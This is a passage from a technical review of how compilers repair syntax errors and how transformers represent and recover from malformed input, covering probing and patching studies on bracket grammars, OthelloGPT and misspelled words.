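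Saha proved that if the best repair needs *d* edits, this procedure makes at most 4*d*² edits with a fixed positive probability, and repeating it raises that probability. A more elaborate version stays much closer to the minimum and still runs in nearly linear time. Both work because brackets have a very simple grammar, so they don't carry over directly to Python or Java.

### Seq2Parse: predicting which errors to consider

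Most of the 641 error rules are irrelevant to any one mistake. Seq2Parse, built by Sakkas and colleagues, uses a transformer to pick a few likely ones, and an Earley parser then searches with only those. First, an ordinary Earley parser condenses the parts of the program it can already analyse, replacing a complete function with the single symbol `Stmt`, for example. This cuts the average length from 87 tokens to 43. The transformer reads the shortened sequence and assigns each error rule a score. In the fastest version, it selects 14 rules for a typical program. On the program ending in `return b +`, a version with ten predicted rules took less than two seconds and deleted the plus sign, as the user had done.

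The researchers tested the system on 15,000 programs from PythonTutor, a website where people run and visualise their code. They counted a repair as correct if it gave the same parse as the user's next version that ran without crashing.

| Error rules available to the parser | Programs repaired | First repair matches the user's | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most common | 79.9% | 16.3% | 7.0 s |
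| The 50 most common | 90.9% | 18.6% | 13.6 s |
| About 14, chosen by the transformer | 94.2% | 21.2% | 2.1 s |

The system can thus make nearly every program valid, but its first repair matches the user's own fix only about one time in five. Choosing rules with a transformer saves a great deal of time and raises the match rate by less than three percentage points over a fixed list of 50 rules. The paper also reports that Seq2Parse finds the user's fix in 34.6% of cases, but that figure comes from a slower version that returns up to five suggestions and found a repair for only 61% of the programs.

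The user's own fix is an imperfect standard. One user wrote `print` without the brackets that current Python requires, then deleted the whole line, whereas Seq2Parse added the brackets. Sakkas and colleagues asked 39 people to rate fixes for programs where the system and the user had disagreed, without telling them which was which. On average, people preferred the users' fixes, rating them 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.9 for the system's. Of the 48 programs with enough ratings to compare, the user's fix was significantly more helpful for 16 and the system's for 7, with no clear difference for the rest. Some repairs that count as failures in the table were therefore reasonable.

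### Considine: listing every nearby valid string

Considine's system, Tidyparse, separates finding the possible repairs from judging which one is likely. It begins with a *Levenshtein automaton*, a network of states that accepts every string within a chosen edit distance of the input. Each state records how many input tokens the automaton has processed and how many edits it has used. For the damaged string and a limit of one edit, there are 7 × 2 = 14 states. Reading the expected token advances one step along the input without using an edit. An insertion uses an edit without advancing, a substitution uses an edit and advances one step, and a deletion uses an edit to skip an input token.

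This automaton accepts 73 different strings, most of them malformed. To remove those, Considine combines it with the grammar, using a construction from 1961. Each new nonterminal is a triple (*p*, A, *r*), which stands for a phrase of type A that leads the automaton from state *p* to state *r*. A rule A → B C becomes

(*p*, A, *r*) → (*p*, B, *q*) (*q*, C, *r*)

for every state *q* that could lie between them. The combined grammar generates exactly the strings that are both valid and close enough. For the damaged string, those are `( [ x ] ) ; x` and `( x ) ; x`.

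Broken Python code may have far too many candidate repairs to list. Tidyparse therefore uses a fast statistical model to collect up to 512 promising ones, and a transformer then ranks them by comparing each with the broken original. The search goes one edit beyond the minimum distance, so it can find many fixes that Aho and Peterson's method would rule out.

Considine tested it on 2,238 errors from Stack Overflow, chosen to cover different lengths and fixes of one, two and three edits. The human fix ranked first in 659 cases (29%) and in the top ten in 1,285 (57%). In another 349 cases, the system found the fix but ranked it lower. The remaining 604 fixes were beyond the edit distance searched. All of them needed three edits, since the search always extends to at least two.

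Considine also ran Seq2Parse, the neural repair system BIFI, and OpenAI's small general-purpose model GPT-5.4 mini on the same errors. The ranges below cover eight groups of snippets, from the shortest to the longest.

| First repair matches the human fix | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidyparse | 27–58% | 35–48% | 11–24% |
| Seq2Parse | 21–41% | 10–14% | 2–9% |
| BIFI | 18–33% | 11–21% | 2–5% |
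| GPT-5.4 mini | 40–63% | 4–22% | 3–10% |

GPT-5.4 mini had no grammar or list of candidates, yet it beat Tidyparse on one-edit errors in every group of snippets with 20 or more tokens. Its accuracy fell sharply when the fix needed two edits. The prompt put it at a disadvantage by replacing all names, numbers and text in the code with placeholders, which removed many of the clues to what the programmer wanted. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since, so the drop at two edits is weak evidence about what current models can repair.

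## What each strategy would look like inside a transformer

By the time it reaches the semicolon in `( [ x ) ; x`, a parser in panic mode has discarded the first item, and a minimum-distance parser has replaced it with a valid one. An error-correcting Earley parser has kept several possible versions, each with an error count. If a transformer uses one of these strategies, its hidden states should reflect that. The predictions below are inferences from the algorithms' definitions, and very few experiments have tested them directly.

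### What causal masking rules out

Because of causal masking, a transformer cannot revise the hidden states at `(`, `[` and `x` once `)` arrives, so any repair has to appear at `)` or later. A parser can insert `]`, but a transformer has no position between `x` and `)` for the missing bracket, so the hidden state at `)` would have to represent the closing of both brackets. If the repair is to delete `[`, the transformer has already computed the state at `x` as an `x` inside a square bracket, and every later position can still attend to that state. The model can only give `[` less weight from then on, or add something at `)` that cancels its effect. In panic mode, a parser pops its stack, but a transformer keeps all its earlier states and can only "discard" them by not using them at later positions.

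A model can get round the limit by reading the text twice. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) points out that if the input is repeated, tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. The `[` in the second copy comes after the `)` in the first, so its hidden state could mark it as unclosed. A model that writes out its reasoning could do something similar, because every token it writes comes after the whole input.

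Even a perfect repair would not exactly reproduce the hidden states of a valid string. The first `)` is the fourth token in the damaged string, the fifth in `( [ x ] ) ; x` and the third in `( x ) ; x`. Researchers therefore have to match tokens by role rather than position. Before comparing states, they also have to measure how much the state at `)` varies among valid strings.

### Predictions that could fail

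In the list grammar, the same tokens can follow the semicolon whatever came before it, so a model can predict them without retaining the first item. Two of the tests below therefore assume a model that has also learned, from valid strings, to copy the first item on request.

| Strategy | Prediction | Test on `( [ x ) ; x` | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic mode | After `;`, the first four tokens have almost no effect, and hidden states match those at a fresh start | Patching: replace the first four hidden states with those from `[ ( x ] ; x`, then ask for a copy | The copy changes with the patch |
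| Minimum-distance repair | From `)` on, hidden states match those for one nearest valid string | Similarity: compare the state at `)` with its counterparts in `( [ x ] ) ; x` and `( x ) ; x`, then ask for a copy | The state is no closer to either than to unrelated valid strings |
| Earley-based correction | Several repairs are active at once, an error count is decodable, and later tokens shift the weights | Probing: train probes for each repair and for the error count on other strings, and apply them at `)` and `;` | Only one repair is ever active, or the count cannot be read |
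| No recovery | Hidden states drift away from those of valid strings, and predictions get worse | Similarity and accuracy: add more valid items and track both | Predictions return to normal after `;` |

The copy would distinguish the first two strategies most clearly. A model that had inserted the missing `]` should write `( [ x ] )`, and one that had deleted the unmatched `[` should write `( x )`. After panic mode, the model would have nothing to copy. An exact copy, `( [ x )`, would be evidence against panic mode but would not show whether the model had also formed a repair.

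The next-token prediction at `)` is also informative, and needs no probe. At that point six different single edits would make the text so far the beginning of a valid string:

| Possible mistake | What the writer meant so far | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| `]` is missing | `( [ x ] )` | `;` or the end |
| `[` is stray | `( x )` | `;` or the end |
| `)` should be `]` | `( [ x ]` | `)` |
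| `[` should be `(` | `( ( x )` | `)` |
| `)` is stray | `( [ x` | `]` |
| `(` is missing before `x` | `( [ ( x )` | `]` |

A model that tracks several possible repairs should spread its probability over `;`, the end, `)` and `]`. When the semicolon arrives, the last four explanations each need at least one more edit, so their probability should drop sharply. A model that commits to a single repair at `)` should predict only what that repair allows. If it had treated `)` as a mistyped `]`, the semicolon would look like a second error.

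There is some evidence that transformers can carry two analyses of the same text at once. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentence openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the subject of the next clause. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. In the small model Pythia-70m, features for both readings were active together. Turning up the features for one reading and switching off those for the other reversed the model's preferred continuation. Doing the same to random features had no effect. These sentences are grammatical, so it remains an open question whether a model also carries two repairs of malformed text.

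Another of Hanna and Mueller's results fits none of the four rows. They gave a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. The model answered 71% to 83% of such questions correctly. However, the features behind its answers hardly overlapped with those it had used to analyse the sentence openings, and many had nothing to do with syntax. A model may therefore answer correctly without parsing the sentence correctly.

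### Weighing the repairs: the noisy-channel account

Minimum-distance repair cannot choose between `( [ x ] ) ; x` and `( x ) ; x`, because both are one edit away. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have a theory that can. In the *noisy-channel account*, a reader treats the text as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer meant, and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

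The first factor on the right is the *prior*, which is how likely anyone was to write the intended sentence. The second is the *likelihood*, the chance that the intended sentence would turn into the one observed. The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, made the likelihood depend on edit distance. In a simplified form, with *d* for the distance and a cost of *λ* bits per edit,

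P(seen | intended) ∝ 2^(−*λd*)

The most probable intended string is then the one with the smallest *λd* − log₂ P(intended). If all candidates have the same prior, the second term is the same for each, so the most probable string is the one with the smallest *d*. Minimum-distance repair is therefore the special case in which all intended strings are equally likely and all edits are equally unlikely. (This requires finitely many candidates, because infinitely many strings cannot all have the same positive probability.) If the priors differ but *λ* is very large, candidates are ranked by distance and the prior only breaks ties, which is how Bavishi and colleagues' LaMirage ranked its repairs.

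Some invented numbers show how the account breaks the tie between the two repairs of the damaged string. Both repairs end in `; x`, so only the first item affects the choice between them.

| Intended item | Prior | Error needed | Error rate | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `( [ x ] )` | 0.02 | `]` left out | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 0.375 |
| `( x )` | 0.10 | stray `[` | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.625 |

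Omissions are three times as common as stray tokens here, but the shorter item is five times as common as the longer one to begin with, so the shorter item is more probable overall. An omission rate above 0.05 would reverse the result.

The account can also favour a more distant repair. Suppose a writer was changing `( x )` to `[ x ]` and stopped halfway. The string they meant would be two edits from the damaged one, which is very unlikely if we treat the edits as independent accidents. But stopping halfway is a single event. If it happened 2% of the time and `[ x ]` had a prior of 0.10, the product would be 0.002, higher than the product in either row of the table.

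People do seem to weigh errors in roughly this way. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested four predictions of the account, and all four held:

- Readers leaned towards plausible meanings, especially when the plausible wording was only a few edits away.
- They treated missing words differently from extra ones. The account predicts this because an omission removes one of the few words in the sentence, whereas a stray word could be any word in the language, which makes each particular stray word less likely.
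- They departed from the literal meaning more often when the text seemed error-prone.
- They did so less often when strange meanings were more common.

*Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* goes further by giving each type of error its own probability, which depends on the intended sentence. For "The gift for the children are under the bed", a reader has to weigh the chance that "are" should be "is" against the chance that "gift" should be "gifts".

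Researchers could also test this in transformers by filling a prompt with strings that lack closing brackets, then presenting the damaged string and asking for a copy. If the model weighs probabilities, its answers should shift from `( x )` towards `( [ x ] )`. Pure minimum-distance repair gives no reason to expect a shift, because the distances stay the same.

Levy also proposed a measure of how strongly a new word suggests an earlier mistake. In "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee", readers slow down at "tossed". The sentence is grammatical, but at that word it becomes more likely that the writer meant something close to it, such as "The coach smiled as the player tossed a frisbee". Levy's *error identification signal* is the size of this change in belief about the earlier words:

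signal = Σ P_new(*w*) log₂ [ P_new(*w*) / P_old(*w*) ]

The sum runs over the possible earlier texts *w*. We can use it to ask whether the writer meant to type `[`. Before `)` arrives, the table's numbers give the stray reading a weight of 0.001 against 0.02 for the intended one, or a probability of about 5%. After `)`, that probability rises to 62.5%, and the signal is about 1.8 bits. With `]` instead, the signal would have been about 0.07 bits. In a transformer, a probe for "that bracket was stray" should show a similar jump at `)`.

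### What a forbidden token does to a predictor

The noisy-channel account needs an error rate, and a model trained only on valid strings has never seen an error. The theory of optimal prediction makes the difficulty precise. It describes text as the output of a *hidden Markov model*, a source that moves at random among unseen states and emits a token with each move. (These states belong to the source and are unrelated to a transformer's hidden states.) A *belief state* *η* lists the probability of each source state, given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating it when token *x* arrives:

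*η*′ = *ηT*(*x*) / (*ηT*(*x*)**1**)

*T*(*x*) is a matrix of the probabilities that the source emits *x* while moving from one state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*.

One of their sources repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. After two 1s in a row, an observer knows that the second was the random digit and that the next token must be 0. A third 1 has probability zero, so if one appears, the update rule gives 0/0. The same thing happens in the list grammar. Only `]` is possible after `( [ x`, so an ideal predictor of valid strings has no defined belief state after reading `)`.

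Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources like this one. For a source with three states, the belief states form a fractal pattern when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's final hidden states recovered the pattern, and when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in six pretrained language models. They prompted the models with long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, and linear probes recovered the belief states with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Both studies used only sequences that the source could produce.

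When a real network reads a forbidden token, it still computes a hidden state and gives every possible next token some probability. Training on valid strings never corrects those predictions, so even a perfectly trained model could match any of the four rows in the first table.

A model trained only on clean input may still recover from malformed input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The main model still predicted the right next number about half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Number sequences are a favourable case because a few intact terms are enough to reveal the pattern, whereas a missing bracket leaves fewer clues.

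If the training text contains mistakes, a wrong bracket has a small positive probability, so the 0/0 disappears and the belief state becomes a noisy-channel posterior. An ideal predictor only has to keep the distinctions that affect what comes next. After `( [ x ) ;`, both repairs allow the same continuations, so it doesn't have to store their probabilities, 0.375 and 0.625. Failing to find both repairs with probes after the semicolon therefore does not rule out Earley-based correction. The predictor is more likely to keep the error count, because a text with one mistake may well contain more.

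### When the tests mislead

A probe can find information that the model no longer uses. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the output of sources they had built with two unseen variables, then trained them further on a task in which only one of the variables mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, probes could still read the predictively useful part of the other variable at 0.98 of the original level. But swapping in a history that differed only in that variable changed the model's decisions 0.15 times as much as before. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the model's decisions still depended on that variable. By analogy, a model trained to answer helpfully despite typos might still carry information about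 each typo that a probe could read but that no longer affects what the model writes.

A probe can also succeed just by recognising a token and its position. In valid strings of the list grammar, every semicolon falls at an even position, but in the damaged string the semicolon is the fifth token. Starting the strings at random positions would remove this clue.

A negative result from patching can also mislead. When Balcells and colleagues changed the belief state in an early layer, later layers often restored the original prediction. Changes in the last third of the layers worked best. They also inserted random belief states as a control, and these did not move the output towards the target. A patching test for repairs needs the same control, because almost any large change to a hidden state will disturb the output.

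Traces of the error can remain even when similarity is high. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ by a component about 14% as long as the vectors themselves, which may be enough to mark a word as wrong. In Garg and Beck's small models, similarity to the clean run predicted well whether the model would recover, with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. In pretrained models, linear probes detected information that similarity did not capture. Similarity at the last position also doesn't show how the model recovered, because a model that reconstructed the corrupted numbers and one that ignored them would both end up close to the clean run.

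Different algorithms can also produce the same final states. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined a one-layer transformer whose final hidden states matched the belief states of an ideal observer. The observer updates its beliefs one token at a time, but the transformer's attention added up separate corrections from all the earlier tokens at once, giving distant tokens less weight. The hidden states halfway through the layer formed a different pattern. Similarly, if a model's final states matched the nearest valid string, that would not show that the model had searched for it. Failing to find the expected states can also mislead, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts its source perfectly although no linear probe can recover the belief states.

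Researchers can get clearer answers from strings on which the strategies lead to different predictions. In `( [ x ; ] ) ; x`, the first semicolon is a mistake. A model that restarts at semicolons should predict a new item after it, beginning with `(`, `[` or `x`. A model that makes the smallest repair should predict `]` if it ignores the semicolon, or `)` if it treats the semicolon as a mistyped `]`.

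## Transformers trained on artificial grammars, on valid and broken strings

When a model is trained only on strings from a known grammar, researchers can compare its hidden states with the correct parse of each string. Most such studies use valid strings, so they mainly show what a transformer represents about the text before an error occurs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested both valid and damaged strings in *Physics of Language Models*.

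Their main grammars have three terminals, written 1, 2 and 3. Five levels of nonterminals separate the start symbol from the terminals, and each rule turns a symbol into two or three symbols of the next level down. In the hardest grammar, half the strings have at least 247 tokens. The grammars are also ambiguous over short stretches. In one of them, `3 2 2` and `3 2` are both phrases, and another phrase begins with 2. After reading `3 2 2`, a parser can't tell whether the last 2 ends the phrase `3 2 2` or starts a new phrase after `3 2`. The list grammar doesn't have this problem, because a closing bracket always ends its phrase.

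Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, to predict the next token. The training data contained no parse trees. The models could not have memorised the language, since the hardest grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings. Even so, most of the models usually completed a valid prefix correctly. The original GPT-2 design did worst on the hardest grammars, and versions that encode the distance between tokens instead of absolute positions did better.

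A linear probe predicted, for each token, the nonterminal above it at every level of the tree. On the hardest grammar, with a model that uses relative distances, the probe's accuracy ranged from 93% to 100% across levels. On an untrained transformer with random weights, it ranged from 45% to 71%. Another probe predicted the ends of phrases with at least 98.8% accuracy at every level. That result is less impressive because few tokens end a large phrase, so answering "no" every time is nearly always right, and even the untrained transformer scored 99.4% at the highest level.

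The first probe could use hidden states from the whole string, including later tokens. When Allen-Zhu and Li restricted it to the last token of a phrase and that token's immediate neighbours, it still identified the phrase accurately. So the model has this information at about the point where an Earley parser would complete the phrase.

### The case for dynamic programming

The standard way to parse such a grammar is dynamic programming over stretches of the text. Let DP(*i*, *j*, A) be true if the tokens after position *i*, up to and including position *j*, can form a phrase of type A. For a rule A → B C,

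DP(*k*, *j*, A) is true if DP(*k*, *i*, B) and DP(*i*, *j*, C) are both true for some *i* between *k* and *j*.

A finished item in one of Earley's lists records the same kind of fact. To combine B and C, a transformer working at position *j* has to fetch what it stored at position *i*, where B ended. Predicting the next token requires a similar lookup, because the next token depends on which larger phrases are still incomplete.

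The attention patterns fit this account. Allen-Zhu and Li first subtracted the average attention for each distance, since heads favour certain distances regardless of the text. The remaining attention was strongest between the end of one phrase and the nearest earlier phrase end. They conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming but don't identify a particular algorithm. A dynamic program can fill in its table in an enormous number of orders and split three-part rules in different ways. All these versions need the same facts about the correct tree, so finding those facts in the hidden states can't show which version the model uses.

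One of the study's models makes even the general conclusion less certain. Its attention weights were fixed in advance, so each head averaged over a set number of preceding tokens. It could not direct attention to phrase ends specifically, yet the probe recovered its nonterminals just as accurately, at 93% to 100%. It also predicted the hardest grammar better than the original GPT-2 design, but less well than the models that use relative distances. Attention to phrase ends may therefore improve prediction, but a model can hold the same information without it. Allen-Zhu and Li also did not intervene on the hidden states to test whether the models use the information the probes found.

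### Counting brackets and matching them

Later studies did intervene, using simpler languages and much smaller models. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on strings of brackets. Some languages had one kind of bracket, and others had up to six. Each kind had to balance separately, but different kinds could cross, as in `( [ ) ]`. A program can check such strings by counting the open brackets of each kind, and probes could read these counts from the hidden states. With one kind of bracket, the linear probe was 49 percentage points more accurate than a control probe trained on scrambled labels. With six kinds, the gap was 86 points for one of the counts. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the counts are easier to read with more kinds because each count changes less often.

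A model that only counted brackets would not detect the error in `( [ x ) ; x` until the end of the string. Counts alone don't rule out crossed brackets, so after `( [ x )` a `]` could still come later. To detect the error at `)`, the model must also track that `[` was the last bracket opened.

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether the same kind of model uses the counts. The method takes the main direction **w** in the weights of the depth probe and removes it from each hidden state *h*:

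*h*′ = *h* − *α*(**w** · *h*)**w**

Removing the direction completely (*α* = 1) reduced the share of strings on which the model made every prediction correctly to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, Singh changed only the final hidden states, just before the model converts them into predictions, and did not rerun the transformer. In these languages a closing bracket is legal exactly when its count is above zero, so the depth direction probably overlaps with the one the output layer uses to determine which brackets are allowed. The experiment shows that the output depends on this direction, but not that earlier steps in the transformer use depth.

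In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models on properly nested sequences with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket. A probe could read the nesting depth from the hidden states, but removing the depth directions from those states hardly changed the predictions. When a closing bracket was due, the models relied on attention from that position to the most recent bracket still open. Blocking that one connection reduced accuracy on distant bracket pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection.

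The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Singh's models only needed counts, whereas Sharma and colleagues' models had to produce the right kind of bracket, which depth does not determine. Depth may still help the latter models find the open bracket, since removing the probe directions from the vectors that set the attention weights sharply reduced attention to that bracket. The algorithm also varied between training runs, even in this small setting. One model trained from a different random start matched brackets in its first layer instead of its second.

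Some models predict well without cleanly separating the states a parser would need. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, compared transformers with *finite automata*, machines that read one token at a time and move between a fixed set of states. They proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision and no encoding of token positions can recognise only languages whose automaton never returns to a state it has left. Strings that start with b form such a language, but strings that end with b don't, because their automaton returns to the accepting state at each new run of b's. After training on strings of up to 40 tokens, the best runs scored 100% on longer strings for the first language and 64.8% for the second.

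Li and Cotterell then trained next-token predictors on three other small languages. For two automata that never return to a state after leaving it, the hidden states for different automaton states formed separate groups. For a third, which does return, they were mixed, and even a nonlinear probe could not separate them perfectly. The best model for that language still predicted 98.3% of tokens acceptably. The groups in the plots include the *rejecting state*, which an automaton enters for good once a string has broken the rules. A transformer can thus mark a string as broken when its task depends on it, as it does under Li and Cotterell's definition, where the correct output after a rejection is a special symbol. Their theory may not carry over to ordinary language models, most of which do encode token positions.

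### Damaging the prefix

Researchers often avoid invalid strings because a model can learn to reject them for the wrong reason. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses only valid bracket strings because it is hard to design invalid ones that rule out shortcuts. In an experiment in *Patterning* (2026), the invalid training strings always have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a classifier can score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by the shortcut of comparing the two totals. Only strings with equal totals and bad nesting, such as `) (`, can distinguish the two methods.

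Allen-Zhu and Li had the model continue a damaged string instead of classifying it. They took the first 50 tokens of a valid string and gave each token a 15% chance of being replaced with a random terminal. The model then wrote the rest. A continuation counted as correct if it formed a valid string when joined to the original, uncorrupted prefix. A model that repaired the prefix in some other reasonable way could therefore fail.

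They also trained models on damaged text. The best results, all at low temperature (a setting that makes a model favour its most probable tokens), were as follows:

| Damage in the training strings | Correct continuations of a damaged prefix |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Tokens replaced at random, 15% of the time | about 79% |
| Lowest-level nonterminals replaced at random, 10% of the time | about 82% |
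| Lowest-level nonterminals replaced by a fixed alternative, 5% of the time | about 60% |

The models that did best had trained on strings with errors in whole phrases, even though the test always damaged individual tokens. They had apparently learned something more general than how to undo one type of damage. The share of damaged training strings made little difference, and models did well whether Allen-Zhu and Li damaged a tenth of the strings or all of them.

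The model trained on clean text sometimes recovers too. With only three terminals, about a third of the random replacements would reproduce the original token, so roughly 10% of the tokens change. The chance that all 50 tokens stay unchanged is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200, which is far too low to explain a success rate of 30%.

### The mode switch

At temperature 1, a model samples tokens with exactly the probabilities it has learned. At this setting, the models trained on damaged text mostly continue correct prefixes correctly but always make further mistakes after damaged ones. With no prefix, they produce faulty strings about as often as the training data contained them. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a *mode switch*.

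An ideal predictor would also expect more errors after seeing one. Suppose a tenth of the training strings are damaged, and only those contain errors. One definite error in the prefix then raises the probability that the string is damaged from 10% to 100%, so the predictor should expect more errors at the usual rate for damaged strings. If each new token has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of writing 200 more without a mistake is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion.

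Sampling at low temperature hides this expectation of errors. A temperature *τ* changes each probability *p* to a value proportional to *p*^(1/*τ*). Suppose the grammar allows only one next token, and the model gives it 90% and each of two wrong tokens 5%. At *τ* = 0.1, each wrong token becomes (0.05/0.9)¹⁰ times as likely as the right one, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The model then almost never writes an error, so its text looks like that of a model that detected nothing wrong. The 10% it gives to errors is visible only in the probabilities before temperature is applied.

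No compiler strategy behaves like this. Once a parser has skipped or repaired an error, it goes back to the normal rules, and nothing in those rules would make it produce new mistakes. The noisy-channel account fits better, because in that account an error is evidence about both the damaged word and the source of the text.

The four strategies set out in the previous section fare differently against these results:

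- **Panic mode** is hard to reconcile with success rates around 80%. Errors come about every ten tokens, so a model that discarded everything up to the last one would usually have little left from which to work out the unfinished phrases. The grammar also has no obvious synchronizing token, since each terminal occurs in many kinds of phrase.
- **Minimum-distance repair** could produce the low-temperature results. Nobody has calculated how often the nearest valid prefix would lead to a correct continuation, so 82% might be close to the best possible score or well below it. This strategy alone would not cause new errors at temperature 1.
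- **Earley-based correction** keeps an error count, which could trigger the mode switch. A single yes-or-no signal would work just as well, and the results do not show that the model keeps several repairs in play.
- **No recovery** describes most of the failures of the model trained on clean text, but not its successes.

Allen-Zhu and Li's corruption tests measured only outputs, not hidden states. The mode switch implies that some information about the damage reaches the computation of later tokens. It does not show where that information is, or whether the model also holds a repaired version of the prefix.

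### Reading hidden states after an illegal token

No published study seems to have probed a transformer's parse state after a mismatched closing bracket. Sharma and colleagues came close when they swapped an opening bracket for one of another kind. At the swapped bracket, a probe always decoded the new kind, never the original. But the text up to that point was still the beginning of a valid string, so the model had no error to repair. Their attention measurements could be extended to strings with a mismatched closing bracket. After `( [ x )`, attention to `[` would suggest that the model treats `)` as a stray, while attention to `(` would suggest that it treats `)` as a mistyped `]`.

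Researchers have studied the bracket errors that larger pretrained models make themselves. *Failure by Interference* (2025) found that many components contribute to closing brackets in code and that no single mechanism controls it. A probe for a single parser state might therefore miss much of what such a model does.

The closest experiment on hidden states uses the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict moves from random legal games. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of the model's predicted moves are legal, and that earlier work found it tracks the board in its hidden states and uses that record to predict moves.

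Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and left the earlier moves unchanged. A linear probe on the hidden state at that move separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and a ROC-AUC of 0.94. A second probe, which also identified the rule that was broken, was 78% accurate and did worst on moves onto occupied squares. The model was trained without illegal moves, so hidden states can encode a violation even when the training data contains none.

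The probes themselves did learn from labelled illegal moves. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no such labels. It measures how far the hidden state *z* moves from one turn to the next:

*d*(*t*) = ‖*z*(*t*) − *z*(*t* − 1)‖

The detector compares these distances with those at the same stage of legal games, and gives a higher score when the steps from the suspect move onwards are shorter than usual relative to the steps before it. Its ROC-AUC was only 0.68, or about 0.75 when the researchers first passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder. At the threshold they chose, it also flagged 37% of the legal comparison moves. It also has to wait for three more moves, and in these tests those moves came from the original game, so they may not have suited the altered board.

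Cao and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the difference that their legality probes detect. The probes also do not show which board state the model keeps after an illegal move. The model might ignore the illegal disc, place it anyway or treat the move as a different one, and each option corresponds to a different way of repairing a broken string.

A model can fail on unusual games even when probes accurately recover the board state from its activations. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa and others, who tested a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. When they replaced even a few of its moves with other *legal* ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. A version trained on random games did not have this weakness, perhaps because it had seen a much wider range of positions.

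For general-purpose models, the evidence again comes from outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives an example in which several models had to evaluate a chess position with a white pawn on the first rank, where no white pawn can stand. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and named the misplaced pawn. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat all returned a score, as did the conventional chess engine Stockfish. DeepSeek Chat's answer included a field for errors, which it left empty. We can't tell from the scores whether the four language models missed the pawn or registered it and answered anyway.

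## Misspelled and fragmented words: how models rebuild them

In the artificial grammars, each symbol is one token, so one error changes one token. A spelling mistake in ordinary text can do more damage because the model receives tokens instead of letters. Tsuji and colleagues give the example of "young", which is a single token. If someone types "youneg", the tokenizer produces "you" and "neg", and the model has to rebuild the word from pieces that normally mean something else.

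Language models routinely merge fragments into words, a process researchers call *detokenization*, because tokenizers can split even correctly spelled words. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A typo adds a second problem, because the merged fragments may not spell any word.

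### Merging the fragments of a correct word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how models merge fragments of correctly spelled words. They split one-token words at random, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts". At every layer, they compared the hidden state at the last fragment with the model's *input embeddings*, the initial vectors for each token in its vocabulary. They counted the word as retrieved if the closest embedding was the one for "cats". In Llama2-7B, the retrieval rate peaked at more than 80% around layer 15 of 32, and 93.2% of the words were retrieved in at least one layer.

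Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find out how the same model does this. In one of their pairs, the model merges "po" + "or" well and "err" + "or" badly. Both end in the same fragment, so any difference at "or" must come from the first fragment, through attention. They copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, which moved the later hidden state towards "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between failure and success.

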